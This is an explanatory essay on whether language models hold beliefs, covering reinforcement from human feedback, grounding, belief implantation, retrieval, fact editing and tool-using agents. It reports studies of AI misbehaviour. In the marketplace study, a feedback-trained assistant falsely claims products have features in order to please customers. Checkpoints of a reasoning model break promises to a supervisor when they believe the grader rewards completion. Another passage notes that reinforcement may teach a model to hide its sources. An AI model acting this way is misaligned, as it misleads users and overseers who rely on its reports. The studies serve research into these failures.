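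RLHF instead uses people's rankings of the model's own replies. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) note that developers pick prompts that could draw out bad replies, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with only one true answer. The developers then tell the raters to apply norms such as honesty, harmlessness and helpfulness.

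In a common version of the next step, the software samples several replies to one prompt, scores them and subtracts the average score from each score. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average replies more likely and those in below-average replies less likely. This doesn't require an example of a correct reply, because the software compares the model's own attempts with each other.

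Training with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a program that compares the language model's final answer with a known solution or runs its code against tests. The program typically gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25, and subtracting it gives each correct attempt +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25.

Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The best possible result then has a simple form:

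new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β),

where r is the reply's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. The table applies this formula to the price question with invented scores and a β of 0.25, treating the three replies as the only possible ones.

| Reply | Probability after matching text | Raters' score | Probability after RLHF | Checker's score | Probability after verifiable rewards |
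|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, the two changes cancel out." | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.03 |
| "Good thinking! It ends up roughly where it began." | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.01 |
| "No, it ends up 4 per cent lower." | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.96 |

These raters like encouragement and haven't done the sum. More careful raters would score the third reply highest, and RLHF would then favour the same answer as the checker does.

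### Is the result still a model of human text?

Shanahan uses the politician Boris Frump to argue that fine-tuning only slightly skews a model of human language. The formula supports part of this description, because this kind of reinforcement multiplies probabilities the model already had and so can't produce a reply whose probability was zero.

Shanahan supports the claim with two thought experiments. In the first, developers get the same result as RLHF by adding a large number of texts written by the raters to the original training data. In the second, an astronomical number of raters start with a model that prints random tokens and reward it whenever a fragment such as "the cat" appears. After a geological length of time, the model writes as well as one trained on text. Shanahan concludes that the finished product matters more than the process that produced it.

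But a slight change in the token probabilities at each step can make a large difference to behaviour. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and a mistake in any of them ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90 per cent of the time will solve the problem about 12 per cent of the time. One that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time will solve it about 82 per cent of the time. An interpretationist may consider the second model a much better candidate for belief, even though its distribution over single tokens barely differs from the first's.

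The thought experiments also assume that a model's history does not matter once its weights are fixed. Many philosophers who study how inner states come to be about things reject this, and the best-known argument that RLHF matters depends on rejecting it.

### Could feedback give words a connection to the world?

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked whether anyone could learn Chinese from nothing but a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. The learner could look up characters and find other characters, but would never learn what any of them stand for. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models face the same problem, with vectors in place of symbols. Readers can interpret a model's output, but that doesn't settle whether the model's own states are about anything. Researchers say that such states need "grounding", a term that Coelho Mollo and Millière find is used for five different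 relations.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A representation and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception or movement | "Football" and the look of a pitch or the feel of a kick |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding and another's | Two people checking that they mean the same thing |
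| Epistemic | A word and a store of information | A medical program's terms and its database of diseases |

Only referential grounding solves Harnad's problem. Linking "football" to a stored image of a pitch connects one representation to another, but we still need to explain why that image represents a pitch. Database entries and the thoughts of two people in conversation need the same explanation. The relations between words could fit many possible worlds, so they don't determine which world the words describe.

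Coelho Mollo and Millière draw two conditions for referential grounding from existing theories. The first is a causal connection that carries information, as smoke carries information about fire. Language models have such a connection through the people who wrote their training text. Cappelen and Dever think this is enough, but Coelho Mollo and Millière think a representation must also be able to be wrong.

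The second condition, a suitable history, makes error possible. Evolution selected certain neurons in the visual cortex because they detect edges, so firing when no edge is present is an error. Smoke has no such function, so smoke without a fire is not an error. A base model's immediate function is to predict the next token, so if a document wrongly states that the country south of Rwanda is Tanzania, "Tanzania" is the correct prediction.

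RLHF can give a model a function that concerns the world. If raters follow a norm of truthfulness, the model scores better when its statements match the facts, so "Tanzania" becomes an error regardless of what is in the document. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this function the "missing ingredient". More tentatively, they suggest that a base model might acquire similar functions in narrow areas, for instance from examples in a prompt or records of board games.

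They do not conclude that such a model knows or understands anything. Neurons that represent edges do not know about edges either. At most, the argument shows that a model trained with RLHF can meet one of the five requirements for belief, a connection to the world.

Shanahan's first thought experiment raises a difficulty for the historical theory. Suppose one developer uses RLHF and another reaches exactly the same weights by training only on extra text. On the historical theory, the first model's statements may be about Burundi in a way that the second's are not, although no test of behaviour or activations could tell the models apart. Defenders of the theory accept such results because they think a thing's function depends on its history. Anyone who ascribes beliefs mainly to predict behaviour has little reason to agree.

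### Do raters reward truth or approval?

Even if history matters, the argument works only if truth explains why some replies scored higher than others. Raters cannot compare a statement directly with the facts, so they rely on what they already know and what they bother to look up. A rater with a map will prefer "Burundi", but one who can't check a claim may prefer whichever reply sounds more confident.

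Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a model can have the function of producing truths and still make many errors. A prey animal often mistakes a harmless noise for a predator, because a false alarm harms it far less than a missed attack, but predators still explain why the alarm evolved. If raters mostly reward agreeable replies, approval explains the model's training as predators explain the alarm, and truth matters only where raters happen to approve of it.

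Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tested what happens when the reward is customer satisfaction. Their title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech that is indifferent to truth. In a simulated marketplace, an assistant had information about three products, while the customer could see only their prices. The customer asked about a feature, such as 5G support. The assistant's information about the cheapest product either confirmed that it had the feature, ruled this out or left it open. The researchers compared small Llama models before and after RLHF aimed at immediate satisfaction. One of them, Llama 3 8B, claimed that the feature was present in these shares of cases:

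| What the assistant's information indicated | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature not mentioned | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Satisfaction rose sharply, with over 80 per cent of replies receiving the top rating. But the association between the assistant's information and its claims fell from 0.575 to 0.269, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Suppose half of the products have the feature and the assistant always has correct information about which ones do. The figures in the table imply that a "yes" would be right about 88 per cent of the time before RLHF and only 59 per cent afterwards. A true answer would then be largely luck, so it would be unlikely to count as an expression of knowledge, even though the assistant had the information.

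This association is between the assistant's claims and what the researchers showed it. To compare the claims with what the model itself took to be true, Liang and colleagues also asked it a multiple-choice question and treated the probability it gave to "true" as its degree of belief. Their Bullshit Index is 1 minus the strength of the correlation between these probabilities and the model's claims. The index is close to 1 for a model that answers "yes" regardless of its degree of belief, and close to 0 for either an honest model or a consistent liar, since the claims of both depend on what they believe. RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had become less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it.

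A multiple-choice answer is itself an output, so the index shows that two kinds of output differ and does not measure an inner state. The reward also favoured immediate satisfaction and included no separate norm of truthfulness. Coelho Mollo and Millière could therefore accept every figure and reply that this was the wrong sort of feedback. If so, RLHF does not in itself supply what a model needs for belief. Whether it does depends on what a particular model's raters could check and what their instructions told them to prefer. Feedback from expert fact-checkers might supply it, while thumbs-up ratings may teach a model mostly what people enjoy reading.

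### What changes inside the model?

If post-training can separate a model's claims from its information, it might also change how the network stores that information. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the base version of Llama 3.1 8B with a version that had only supervised fine-tuning and with Instruct, the version that had all its post-training.

The researchers first ran a model on a true statement, "The city of Paris is in France", and saved its activations. They then ran it on "The city of Seattle is in France", but replaced the activations at one layer and one token with the saved ones. If this pushed the model's verdict from "false" towards "true", that location carried relevant information. Repeating the test at every layer and token produced a map. Across seven sets of statements, the maps for the base and Instruct models correlated at 0.98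 or higher. The maps leave out weaker effects, because they set the lower half of the range to zero.

Similar locations can still hold different representations, so Du and colleagues also moved activations between the base and post-trained models. Activations from the base model almost always worked in the post-trained models, but the reverse often failed. Post-training therefore seems to keep the old representations usable while adding new ones that the base model cannot use.

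The truth directions were similar too. On statements about cities, a probe trained on the base model classified Instruct's activations correctly 95.9 per cent of the time, compared with 94.7 per cent for a probe trained on Instruct itself. On all six sets of statements, the two probes' accuracies differed by less than four percentage points. But the direction associated with refusing harmful requests changed a great deal. Instruct refused 98 per cent of such requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut this to 1 per cent, but removing the base model's direction left it at 95 per cent. The method can therefore detect changes made by post-training.

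These results suggest that a small model acquires most of its stored geography, and whatever its truth direction tracks, by predicting text. They don't separate the effect of reinforcement from that of the other training stages. The earlier doubt also applies here, since truth directions may mark only what fits the relevant source rather than what a model believes. If they do mark belief, a base model already has most of what it needs to hold beliefs about Burundi, and a chatbot gets this from the base model it is built on.

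### Can training instil a new belief?

Researchers have also tried to give models new beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had a language model write tens of thousands of documents set in a world where a false claim was true. In one such world, bakers make cakes at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. The researchers mixed the documents with an equal number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B to predict the text, without using raters or rewards.

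The model often applied the false claims well beyond the documents, such as using the cake temperature when writing code for a smart oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. It usually kept to such claims after a warning that its training had included something false, and through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. A persuasive prompt also led a model to use the claims in related tasks, but it tended to abandon them when challenged.

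Ordinary truth probes mostly classified the implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. Slocum and colleagues also trained stricter probes, on a smaller Llama model, to separate implanted falsehoods from genuine facts. These probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's original training data ended.

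Plausibility also affected behaviour. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it. In Schwitzgebel's terms, this model seems to fall between believing and not believing the law.

Slocum and colleagues count resistance to challenge as a sign of deep belief. Such resistance shows that the model does more than repeat a sentence. But the other model in the debate was right, and a believer who responds to evidence should sometimes give way to a good argument. The resistance is therefore evidence of persistence, but also partly evidence against the ability to revise that Shanahan and Helton require.

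Training can also change what a model appears to believe about itself. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with six such beliefs, including being incapable and being lovable. The training data for each belief consisted of about 340 short replies that expressed it in everyday situations, such as a late bus. Ten models answered a questionnaire written by clinicians, which offered one reply for each belief in every situation. Before training, the models chose the reply for a given belief 16.7 per cent of the time on average. After training, they chose the reply for the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often, even on kinds of question that the training had not covered, such as how they would cope with a setback or explain an event.

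The effect extended to ordinary factual questions. On questions that both groups could answer, models trained on the reactions of someone who felt incapable said "I don't know" about three to six times as often as those trained on the opposite belief. When "I don't know" was not an option, the two groups gave almost the same number of correct answers. The training had changed how readily the models gave answers they could still retrieve.

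Prompting the models with one of the six beliefs, without any training, also shifted their questionnaire answers towards it. The models could therefore already produce such a character, and training made it the default. Wu and colleagues use "belief" for a pattern of responses and did not test whether contrary evidence would change it. A model that keeps acting as if it were incapable while answering correctly has a disposition that affects its other behaviour as a belief would, but that may not respond to evidence.

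Both projects trained models to predict text, so neither shows what reinforcement adds. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, added reinforcement as a separate step. They trained a small Qwen model on documents about thousands of invented facts, placing the relevant fact in a marked part of the prompt each time, so that it would treat any new fact placed there as its own knowledge. They counted a response as showing belief only if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions about facts not seen in training, the original model met this standard 9 per cent of the time, compared with 65 per cent after training on 100 facts and 86 per cent after training on 10,000.

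The model still sometimes wrote that "the provided facts" supported its answer. Sutradhar and Roger therefore added reinforcement fine-tuning, with a reward of 1 when the model acted on the fact without naming the source and 0 otherwise. The measured belief rate rose further, but it would also rise for a model that had only learned to hide where its information came from. They acknowledge that this makes the measure harder to trust. Under pressure from a user, the model still abandoned the fact more often than models trained on that fact alone.

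Even before the reinforcement step, words such as "false" and "mistaken" were rare in a readout of the model's activations for facts in the marked part of the prompt, so the documents had apparently already produced most of the change in the model's internal response to the facts. Reinforcement most clearly changed whether the model mentioned its source.

### Does a checkable answer solve the problem?

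Verifiable rewards seem to avoid the trouble with raters. Flattery does not affect a program that tests code, so passing the test might give a model a function that concerns whether its work is correct. But a test covers only a sample of what developers want. A model can learn either to solve the problem or to satisfy the grader (the process that scores its output), and both earn the same reward as long as the grader scores correctly.

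In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the two by implanting beliefs with the document method. They used saved versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 from a reinforcement run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents in which the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. They then gave both copies a coding task they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

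| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

In the early version, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high under the first belief as under the second. In the late version, they were nearly 70 times as high, and the choice was often explicit in that version's reasoning.

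A later version of the model might learn more from any document. To check for this, Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless preferences about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, and used documents in which several authorities disagreed. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's supposed preferences tended to influence the model more as reinforcement continued. When the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leaders, or between either of them and European law, the effects changed comparatively little. Better learning from documents in general would probably have strengthened those effects too.

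These results strengthen one part of the case for belief. Beliefs should guide action, and reinforcement made beliefs about the grader guide the model's actions much more strongly. An interpretationist can predict the late version's behavior well by saying that it believes the grader rewards completion and acts to get the reward. But the same training made the model less likely to keep its word when it thought honesty was the losing option.

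### Beliefs and the speaker who expresses them

The best evidence that training can create a factual belief comes from training on text prediction, as in the cake example, rather than from reinforcement. Post-training seems mainly to select one of the many speakers a base model can produce and to determine how that speaker uses the information in the weights. This selection may be superficial, as with a polite tone, or it may change the model's representations, as the longer character training did in the Darwin experiments. Post-training can also strengthen the link between some beliefs and action without creating the facts those beliefs draw on.

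After reinforcement fine-tuning, how closely the speaker's words follow what the model represents as true depends on the reward. Rewarding accurate answers, including admissions of ignorance where they are due, should strengthen the connection, but rewarding pleasant answers weakened it in the marketplace experiment. Knowing that a system has had reinforcement fine-tuning is therefore not enough to tell whether it has moved closer to belief.

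Even an ideal reward normally stops correcting a model when training ends. A model rewarded for accurate directions may have learned to take bridge closures into account, but if a bridge closes after the model's release, it won't receive a lower reward for sending users across it. Information about the closure has to come from the rest of the system or from the user.

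## Does looking things up give a system knowledge?

A product with access to the council's website could retrieve the information that the bridge has closed, even if Ann doesn't mention it. Retrieval copies text into the context window without changing the model's weights. Whether the system then knows about the closure depends on how it selects the text and what happens when the text contradicts something stored in the model.

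### From a question to a passage

Oche, Folashade and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of Key Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG) Systems*, describe the usual steps. Software first cuts the documents into short passages. A separate network turns each passage into a vector, and these vectors form an index. The network then turns the user's question into a vector too. The software multiplies this vector by each passage's vector, number by number, and adds up the products to get a score. Texts with similar meanings have similar vectors, so the software can match a question about "financial earnings" to a passage about "quarterly revenue". A slower network may then read the question together with each high-scoring passage and rank those passages again. The best three to five passages go into the context window with the question, and the model writes its answer.

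The method got its name from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. Their index held 21 million passages from Wikipedia, each 100 words long. In their design, the probability of an answer is a sum over the retrieved documents:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(document | question) × P(answer | question, document).

The first factor is the chance of retrieving a document, which is proportional to e to the power of the document's score. The second is the chance that the model gives this answer with that document in its context window.

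Suppose Ann asks, "Is the bridge into town open?" The index contains an old visitor page, which states that the bridge into town is open every day, and this week's notice that the River Street crossing is shut for repairs. With invented figures, and (2, 1) as the vector for the question, the chance that the system answers "closed" works out as follows:

| Document | Vector | Score | Chance of retrieval | Chance of "closed" given the document | Product |
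|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old visitor page | (1, 1) | 3 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.07 |
| This week's notice | (0, 2) | 2 | 0.27 | 0.95 | 0.26 |

The products add up to 0.33, so the system gives the right answer only a third of the time. The notice is in the index and the model reads it almost perfectly, but the old page scores higher because its wording is closer to the question. If the two scores were swapped, the chance of "closed" would be 0.72. The score measures relevance, not date or truth. When several passages go into the window together, as in the steps Oche and colleagues describe, the network receives both documents and the weighing happens inside it.

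### A system that consults Wikipedia

In the 2022 paper, Shanahan imagines a system that regularly consults Wikipedia or another trustworthy site, then edits its own model to keep the model's predictions accurate. If the model predicted "Tanzania" as the country south of Rwanda, the system would find "Burundi" and change the weights. This looks like the ability to update on evidence, which Shanahan requires of any believer.

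He replies that the argument works only for the whole system, because the model inside it still just predicts sequences and has no more access to the world than before. This seems right, because the comparison with Wikipedia and the decision to make a correction both happen outside the network, so the network itself is not responding to evidence.

Shanahan advises caution even about the whole system. He says that when Alice looks up Burundi, she updates more than a model in her head of which words follow which. She is a language-using animal who shares a world with other speakers, and talk of belief rests on a mutual understanding that comes from a common evolutionary heritage. If ancestry were the whole objection, no machine could overcome it, but Shanahan does not want to rule machines out in principle. His remark is more useful as a question about what else changes when Alice corrects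 her mistake. She will also plan a different route and give a different answer when Bob asks which of Rwanda's neighbours lies to the east. Researchers can check whether an edited model changes in a similar way.

### How far does a correction spread?

Editing techniques look for the weights that link a subject to a fact and overwrite them. Slocum and colleagues, who trained models on documents about cakes baked at 450°F, also tried an editing method, AlphaEdit. They split each invented story into single-sentence edits, such as changing the best temperature for cakes from 350°F to 450°F. The edits often planted one part of the story, but the model failed to use it consistently in related tasks. The model did better on those tasks when given a persuasive prompt instead.

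A test called RippleEdits measures this spread more directly, with questions about facts that should change along with the edited one (*PropMEND*, 2025). Suppose an edit makes Pablo, rather than Luis, the brother of Maria. It follows logically that Maria is Pablo's sister. Working out where Maria's brother was born takes two steps, from Maria to Pablo and from Pablo to his birthplace. Another kind of two-step question starts elsewhere and ends at the edited fact, such as who is the brother of the woman who founded Maria's company.

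*SUIT* (2025) presents a new editing method and compares it with AlphaEdit and an older method, MEMIT, on 100 edits about well-known subjects. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Method | Same fact, with another name for the subject | Logical consequences | Two steps, starting from the edited fact | Two steps, arriving at the edited fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 13% | 19% | 26% | 0% |
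| AlphaEdit | 100% | 21% | 48% | 0% |
| SUIT | 100% | 26% | 50% | 0% |

The two newer methods succeed in changing the edited fact, but the model still gets most of that fact's logical consequences wrong. The three identical zeros may be due as much to the questions as to the methods. An edited model could state that Maria's brother is Pablo and then name someone else as Pablo's sister. The system in Shanahan's thought experiment would therefore become more accurate in individual sentences but less consistent overall, and consistency is one of the requirements for belief.

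Supplying the new fact as text works better. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that in the study that introduced RippleEdits, editing methods scored below 50 per cent and putting the fact in the prompt outperformed them. This is probably because the network processes the new fact and the question together, so it can combine the fact with what it has stored. But the correction lasts only while the text is in the context window. Training on documents can produce changes that both spread and last, but it takes tens of thousands of documents for one story. That is far too many for news such as a bridge closure, so products rely on retrieval instead.

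### What does knowledge add to a true answer?

Suppose the system finds this week's notice and correctly answers that the bridge is closed. To know that the bridge is closed, the system must believe it, and its answer must not be right by luck. We can examine the second condition separately from the first.

A reliable source is one thing that excludes luck. A council page that staff keep up to date is a better source on road closures than weights that stopped changing months ago. Another is sensitivity to error, meaning that the answer would have been different if the facts had been different. Lewis and colleagues tested something close to this with 82 political offices whose holders had changed between December 2016 and December 2018. They gave the same network an index of Wikipedia from one date or the other. When the index and the leaders came from the same date, the system correctly named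 70 per cent of the 2016 leaders and 68 per cent of the 2018 leaders. With the wrong index, accuracy fell to 12 per cent for the 2016 leaders and 4 per cent for the 2018 leaders. The answers closely followed the index, so they were only as current as Wikipedia's editors had made it.

A system with a good source can still be right by luck. Suppose the bridge closed for a week last spring and has now closed again. If the system retrieves last spring's notice and answers "closed", the answer is true, and the notice was accurate when the council wrote it. But the system is right only by luck, like the travellers who follow a mirage and happen to find water. If it had retrieved this week's notice, the same answer would not have been lucky. Users can check which notice the system used if it shows its source, but an answer from the model's weights has no date to check.

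Relying on other people's reports does not rule out knowledge, since Bob relies on them too. Some philosophers hold that people may trust testimony unless they have a reason to doubt it, and others hold that they need independent grounds for thinking the speaker reliable. On either view, a tourist who would believe anything a passer-by said does not gain knowledge just by happening to ask an honest one. The tourist needs some ability to notice when an answer is suspicious.

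Retrieval software seldom provides this ability. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Retrieval Succeeds and Fails*, observe that most methods are designed as if their sources were trustworthy, although even the medical database PubMed contains fraudulent papers. Any resistance to a bad document must then come from what the model has stored.

### When the document and the model disagree

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested five models on 450 questions, mostly about films, books and other creative works. Each question came with one false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director of a film. In the first condition, the model saw only the sentence and the question. In the second, the model had already answered the question before it received the sentence as a new source that disagreed. In the third, which used 100 of the questions, the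 instructions warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to rely on its own knowledge. The table shows how often each model gave the false answer.

| Model | Sentence and question only | After giving its own answer | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
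| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

In the third column, Claude, GPT and Gemini could ignore the sentence when told to, so they were probably treating the original task as reporting what the document said. That would explain why they look as gullible as the tourist in the first column. A pupil answering exam questions about a passage also reports what it says without necessarily believing it. Following a document is therefore weak evidence that a model has changed its view.

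The second column contains some signs of good judgment. Claude switched to the false answer on 95 per cent of the questions about obscure subjects but only 72 per cent of those about well-known ones, judged by how many visits their Wikipedia pages received. For Llama the figures were 85 and 54 per cent. A sensible reader also gives up a poorly supported opinion more readily than a well supported one. However, without any document the models answered only 40 to 62 per cent of the questions correctly, so many of the switches replaced one wrong answer with another. Jeripity Venkata tested whether models kept their correct answers more often than their mistakes, using a version that reminded them of their earlier answer in a single message. Llama adopted the false answer on 83 per cent of the questions it had first got wrong and 57 per cent of those it had got right. The other four models showed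 no significant difference.

Models can also resist text in the context when they should rely on it. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that such text has the least influence on answers about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Looking things up matters most for changing facts, such as who leads a country, because stored answers go out of date. Jeripity Venkata found no comparable effect, but that study used facts about who directed a film, which hardly ever change.

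The network also doesn't seem to contain a simple switch between stored information and the document. Researchers had identified some attention heads that appeared to favour one or the other, but *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes later work in which such heads swapped roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly.

### Can the system tell that it does not know?

Sometimes neither the retrieved text nor the model's own supposed knowledge is good enough, and the model should decline to answer. Dai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *After Retrieval, Before Generation*, wrote 36,266 multiple-choice questions to test this. Both sources were correct for 10 per cent of the questions, only the model's knowledge for 30 per cent, only the retrieved text for 30 per cent, and neither for the remaining 30 per cent, where the right choice was "I don't know". With ordinary retrieval, GPT-3.5 declined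 to answer 6 per cent of all the questions, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model 10 per cent and a small Llama model 2 per cent.

Dai and colleagues supplied each model's "own knowledge" as a written passage so that every model would start from the same information. The test therefore measures how a model chooses between two texts, which may differ from how it chooses between a text and the information stored in its weights.

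Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?*, avoided this problem by first finding out which questions a model could answer unaided. They then added ten passages, either all irrelevant or with one relevant passage among them. These are the results for a small Qwen model on simple factual questions in Chinese:

| Passages supplied | Correct answers and justified refusals | All refusals | Share of answerable questions refused |
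|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 3% | 0% |
| Ten irrelevant | 29% | 36% | 36% |
| One relevant, nine irrelevant | 86% | 0% | 0% |

One good passage doubled the score, even among nine useless ones. Ten useless passages made the model refuse to answer over a third of the questions it could have answered without them. Only about half of its refusals were justified, so it had not become much better at identifying questions it could not answer. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) likewise found that irrelevant evidence lowered models' confidence and accuracy, whereas it should leave a rational believer's confidence unchanged.

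Irrelevant passages are common. Dai and colleagues cite a study that ran Google searches for two standard sets of questions and found that 34 per cent of the top ten pages were irrelevant for one set and 50 per cent for the other.

Both teams improved the results by adding software around the model. Zhou and colleagues had the model answer each question repeatedly, with and without the passages, and used the consistency of its answers to decide whether to trust the stored answer, trust the passages or refuse. With ten irrelevant passages, this raised the original Qwen model's score from 29 to 52 per cent. Dai and colleagues' software estimated how much each question needed outside information and compared the sources with one another. With GPT-3.5, it raised accuracy from 54 to 78 per cent, but the system still declined only about half of the questions it should have. Current products use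 newer or larger models, which may do better unaided. But the experiments support Shanahan's view in one respect, since they show that a system can be better than its model at judging what to trust.

### New evidence or only new input?

A calculator gives a different output when someone presses different keys, but nobody says it has responded to evidence. With retrieval, by contrast, a model's answers usually change in the direction the text supports, its answers to related questions change too, and some models drop their original answers about obscure facts more readily than those about famous ones. It is less clear whether the model comes to hold a new view or only passes on the document's contents.

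Sutradhar and Roger found signs of the latter. When their unmodified Qwen model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always named the prompt as its source. Words such as "false" and "wrong" were also prominent in the readout of its activations. By contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary truth probes mostly classified false claims from a persuasive prompt as true. The results may differ because Slocum and colleagues used the most convincing prompts from 20 attempts, whereas Sutradhar and Roger supplied a bare statement. Alternatively, the probes may have detected only that the claims were consistent with the prompt. Both experiments used falsehoods, and a model may treat a plausible report about a bridge differently.

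The case for belief is somewhat better if the index counts as part of the believer. The bridge notice then lasts from one conversation to the next, and Ann and Ben both hear about the closure. Saying that the system believes the bridge is closed would help someone predict its answers. Still, the system played little part in acquiring this information. Council staff posted the notice, and a program copied it into the index along with everything else on the site. A search that the system starts because it is unsure would come closer to what Bob does when he checks an atlas.

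Retrieval does more for the conditions on knowledge other than belief. It can replace an outdated source with a current one, make answers depend on facts that changed after training, and reduce the role of luck in getting them right. If a system already has beliefs, these improvements could turn some of them into knowledge. They do not show that it has any, because a well-kept timetable has the same advantages and no beliefs. Whether or not the system has beliefs, Ann can learn from it that the bridge is closed, just as she could from the notice.

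## Does acting through tools turn statements into beliefs?

A system with tools, which developers call an agent, can start an inquiry itself by running a search or a program because of something it has just written. This differs from filling an index with documents, which software can do whether or not anyone has a question. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual loop. The software around the model, called a scaffold or harness, carries out each command the model writes, adds the result to the transcript and runs the model again, until the task ends or the agent reaches a limit.

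### A fault in a library's program

Suppose a British library asks an agent why its program undercharges for some late books. One book was due on 27 March 2026 and came back on 30 March, three days late, but the program charged for only two days.

The agent reads the code and writes that the program probably leaves out the day of return. If so, the program should also count two days late for a book due on 10 March and returned on 13 March. The agent issues a command to run the program on those dates, and the scaffold returns a result of three days. The agent then writes that its explanation was wrong and drops its plan to add a day to every late return.

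The agent then looks for something unusual about the end of March. The clocks went forward on 29 March, so only 71 hours passed between the start of the 27th and the start of the 30th. The program divides the hours by 24 and rounds down, which gives two days. If this explanation is right, a book due on 29 March and returned the next day should incur no charge, because the 29th had only 23 hours. The agent runs this test and gets zero. It changes the program to count dates instead of hours, and the program now returns three days, three days and one day for the three cases.

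| Step | What resembles finding out | What could be mere continuation of text |
|---|---|---|
| State a hypothesis | The claim is one that a result could contradict | Written accounts of debugging are full of such guesses |
| Choose an action | The test should give two days if the claim is true and three if it is false | Programmers usually run some test at this point |
| Receive a result | The number depends on the library's code | Nothing, since the model does not write the result |
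| Revise | The agent drops one change and tests for another fault | "I was wrong" is a common sentence after a surprising result |

Every word the agent writes is a sampled continuation, so sampling alone cannot distinguish the two columns. It matters more whether the agent's later steps depend on the test result. If the first test had returned two days, the agent should have kept its original plan. If it would have blamed the clocks either way, it was only continuing the text the way debugging stories usually go.

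We cannot tell from one transcript which kind of agent wrote it. Zhang and Li (2026) prove in *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* that, for any single run, there could be two agents that produce exactly the same commands, results and answer but respond differently when the evidence changes. Researchers therefore have to change the evidence and run the agent again.

### What does action add to talk?

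On many accounts of belief, including interpretationism and dispositionalism, a belief guides what its holder does, given the holder's aims. If a text-only chatbot states that the program leaves out the day of return, an observer can check the statement only against the chatbot's other statements. If an agent writes the same sentence, an observer who attributes the belief to it can also predict which test it will run, which line of code it will change, when it will stop looking and what it will report. This gives the observer more ways to find the attribution wrong, so it is better supported if the predictions hold.

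Bryan Wilder, a computer scientist who also worked on the study of 16 prompts, warns in *Do LLMs have beliefs?* that predictable behaviour is not enough to establish belief, because any behaviour fits some sufficiently bizarre combination of beliefs and preferences. An agent that adds a day to every charge may believe that the program omits one, or it may want the library to make more money. An experiment that infers beliefs from actions must therefore either fix the agent's aims or look for a pattern that should hold whatever those aims are.

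### Do models bet on what they say they believe?

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, fixed the models' aims. They measured seven models' confidence in various claims, then gave the models decisions that ought to depend on it. In one experiment, they gave a model $100 to bet on a prediction market and told it to maximise its expected winnings. If the market probability of an event is m and the model's estimate is p, each dollar bet on the event has an expected profit of p/m − 1 dollars. The model should therefore bet on the event when p is greater than m and against it when p is smaller.

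The researchers first offered the models bets on a fair coin at a market probability of 25 per cent for heads. The expected profit is 0.5/0.25 − 1, or one dollar for every dollar staked, so a model should bet everything on heads. GPT-4o and two Gemini models did this perfectly, and only Google's small Gemma model ever bet on tails. But on real questions about future events, each model bet on the side favoured by its stated confidence at most 79 per cent of the time. The GPT models usually bet on the other side.

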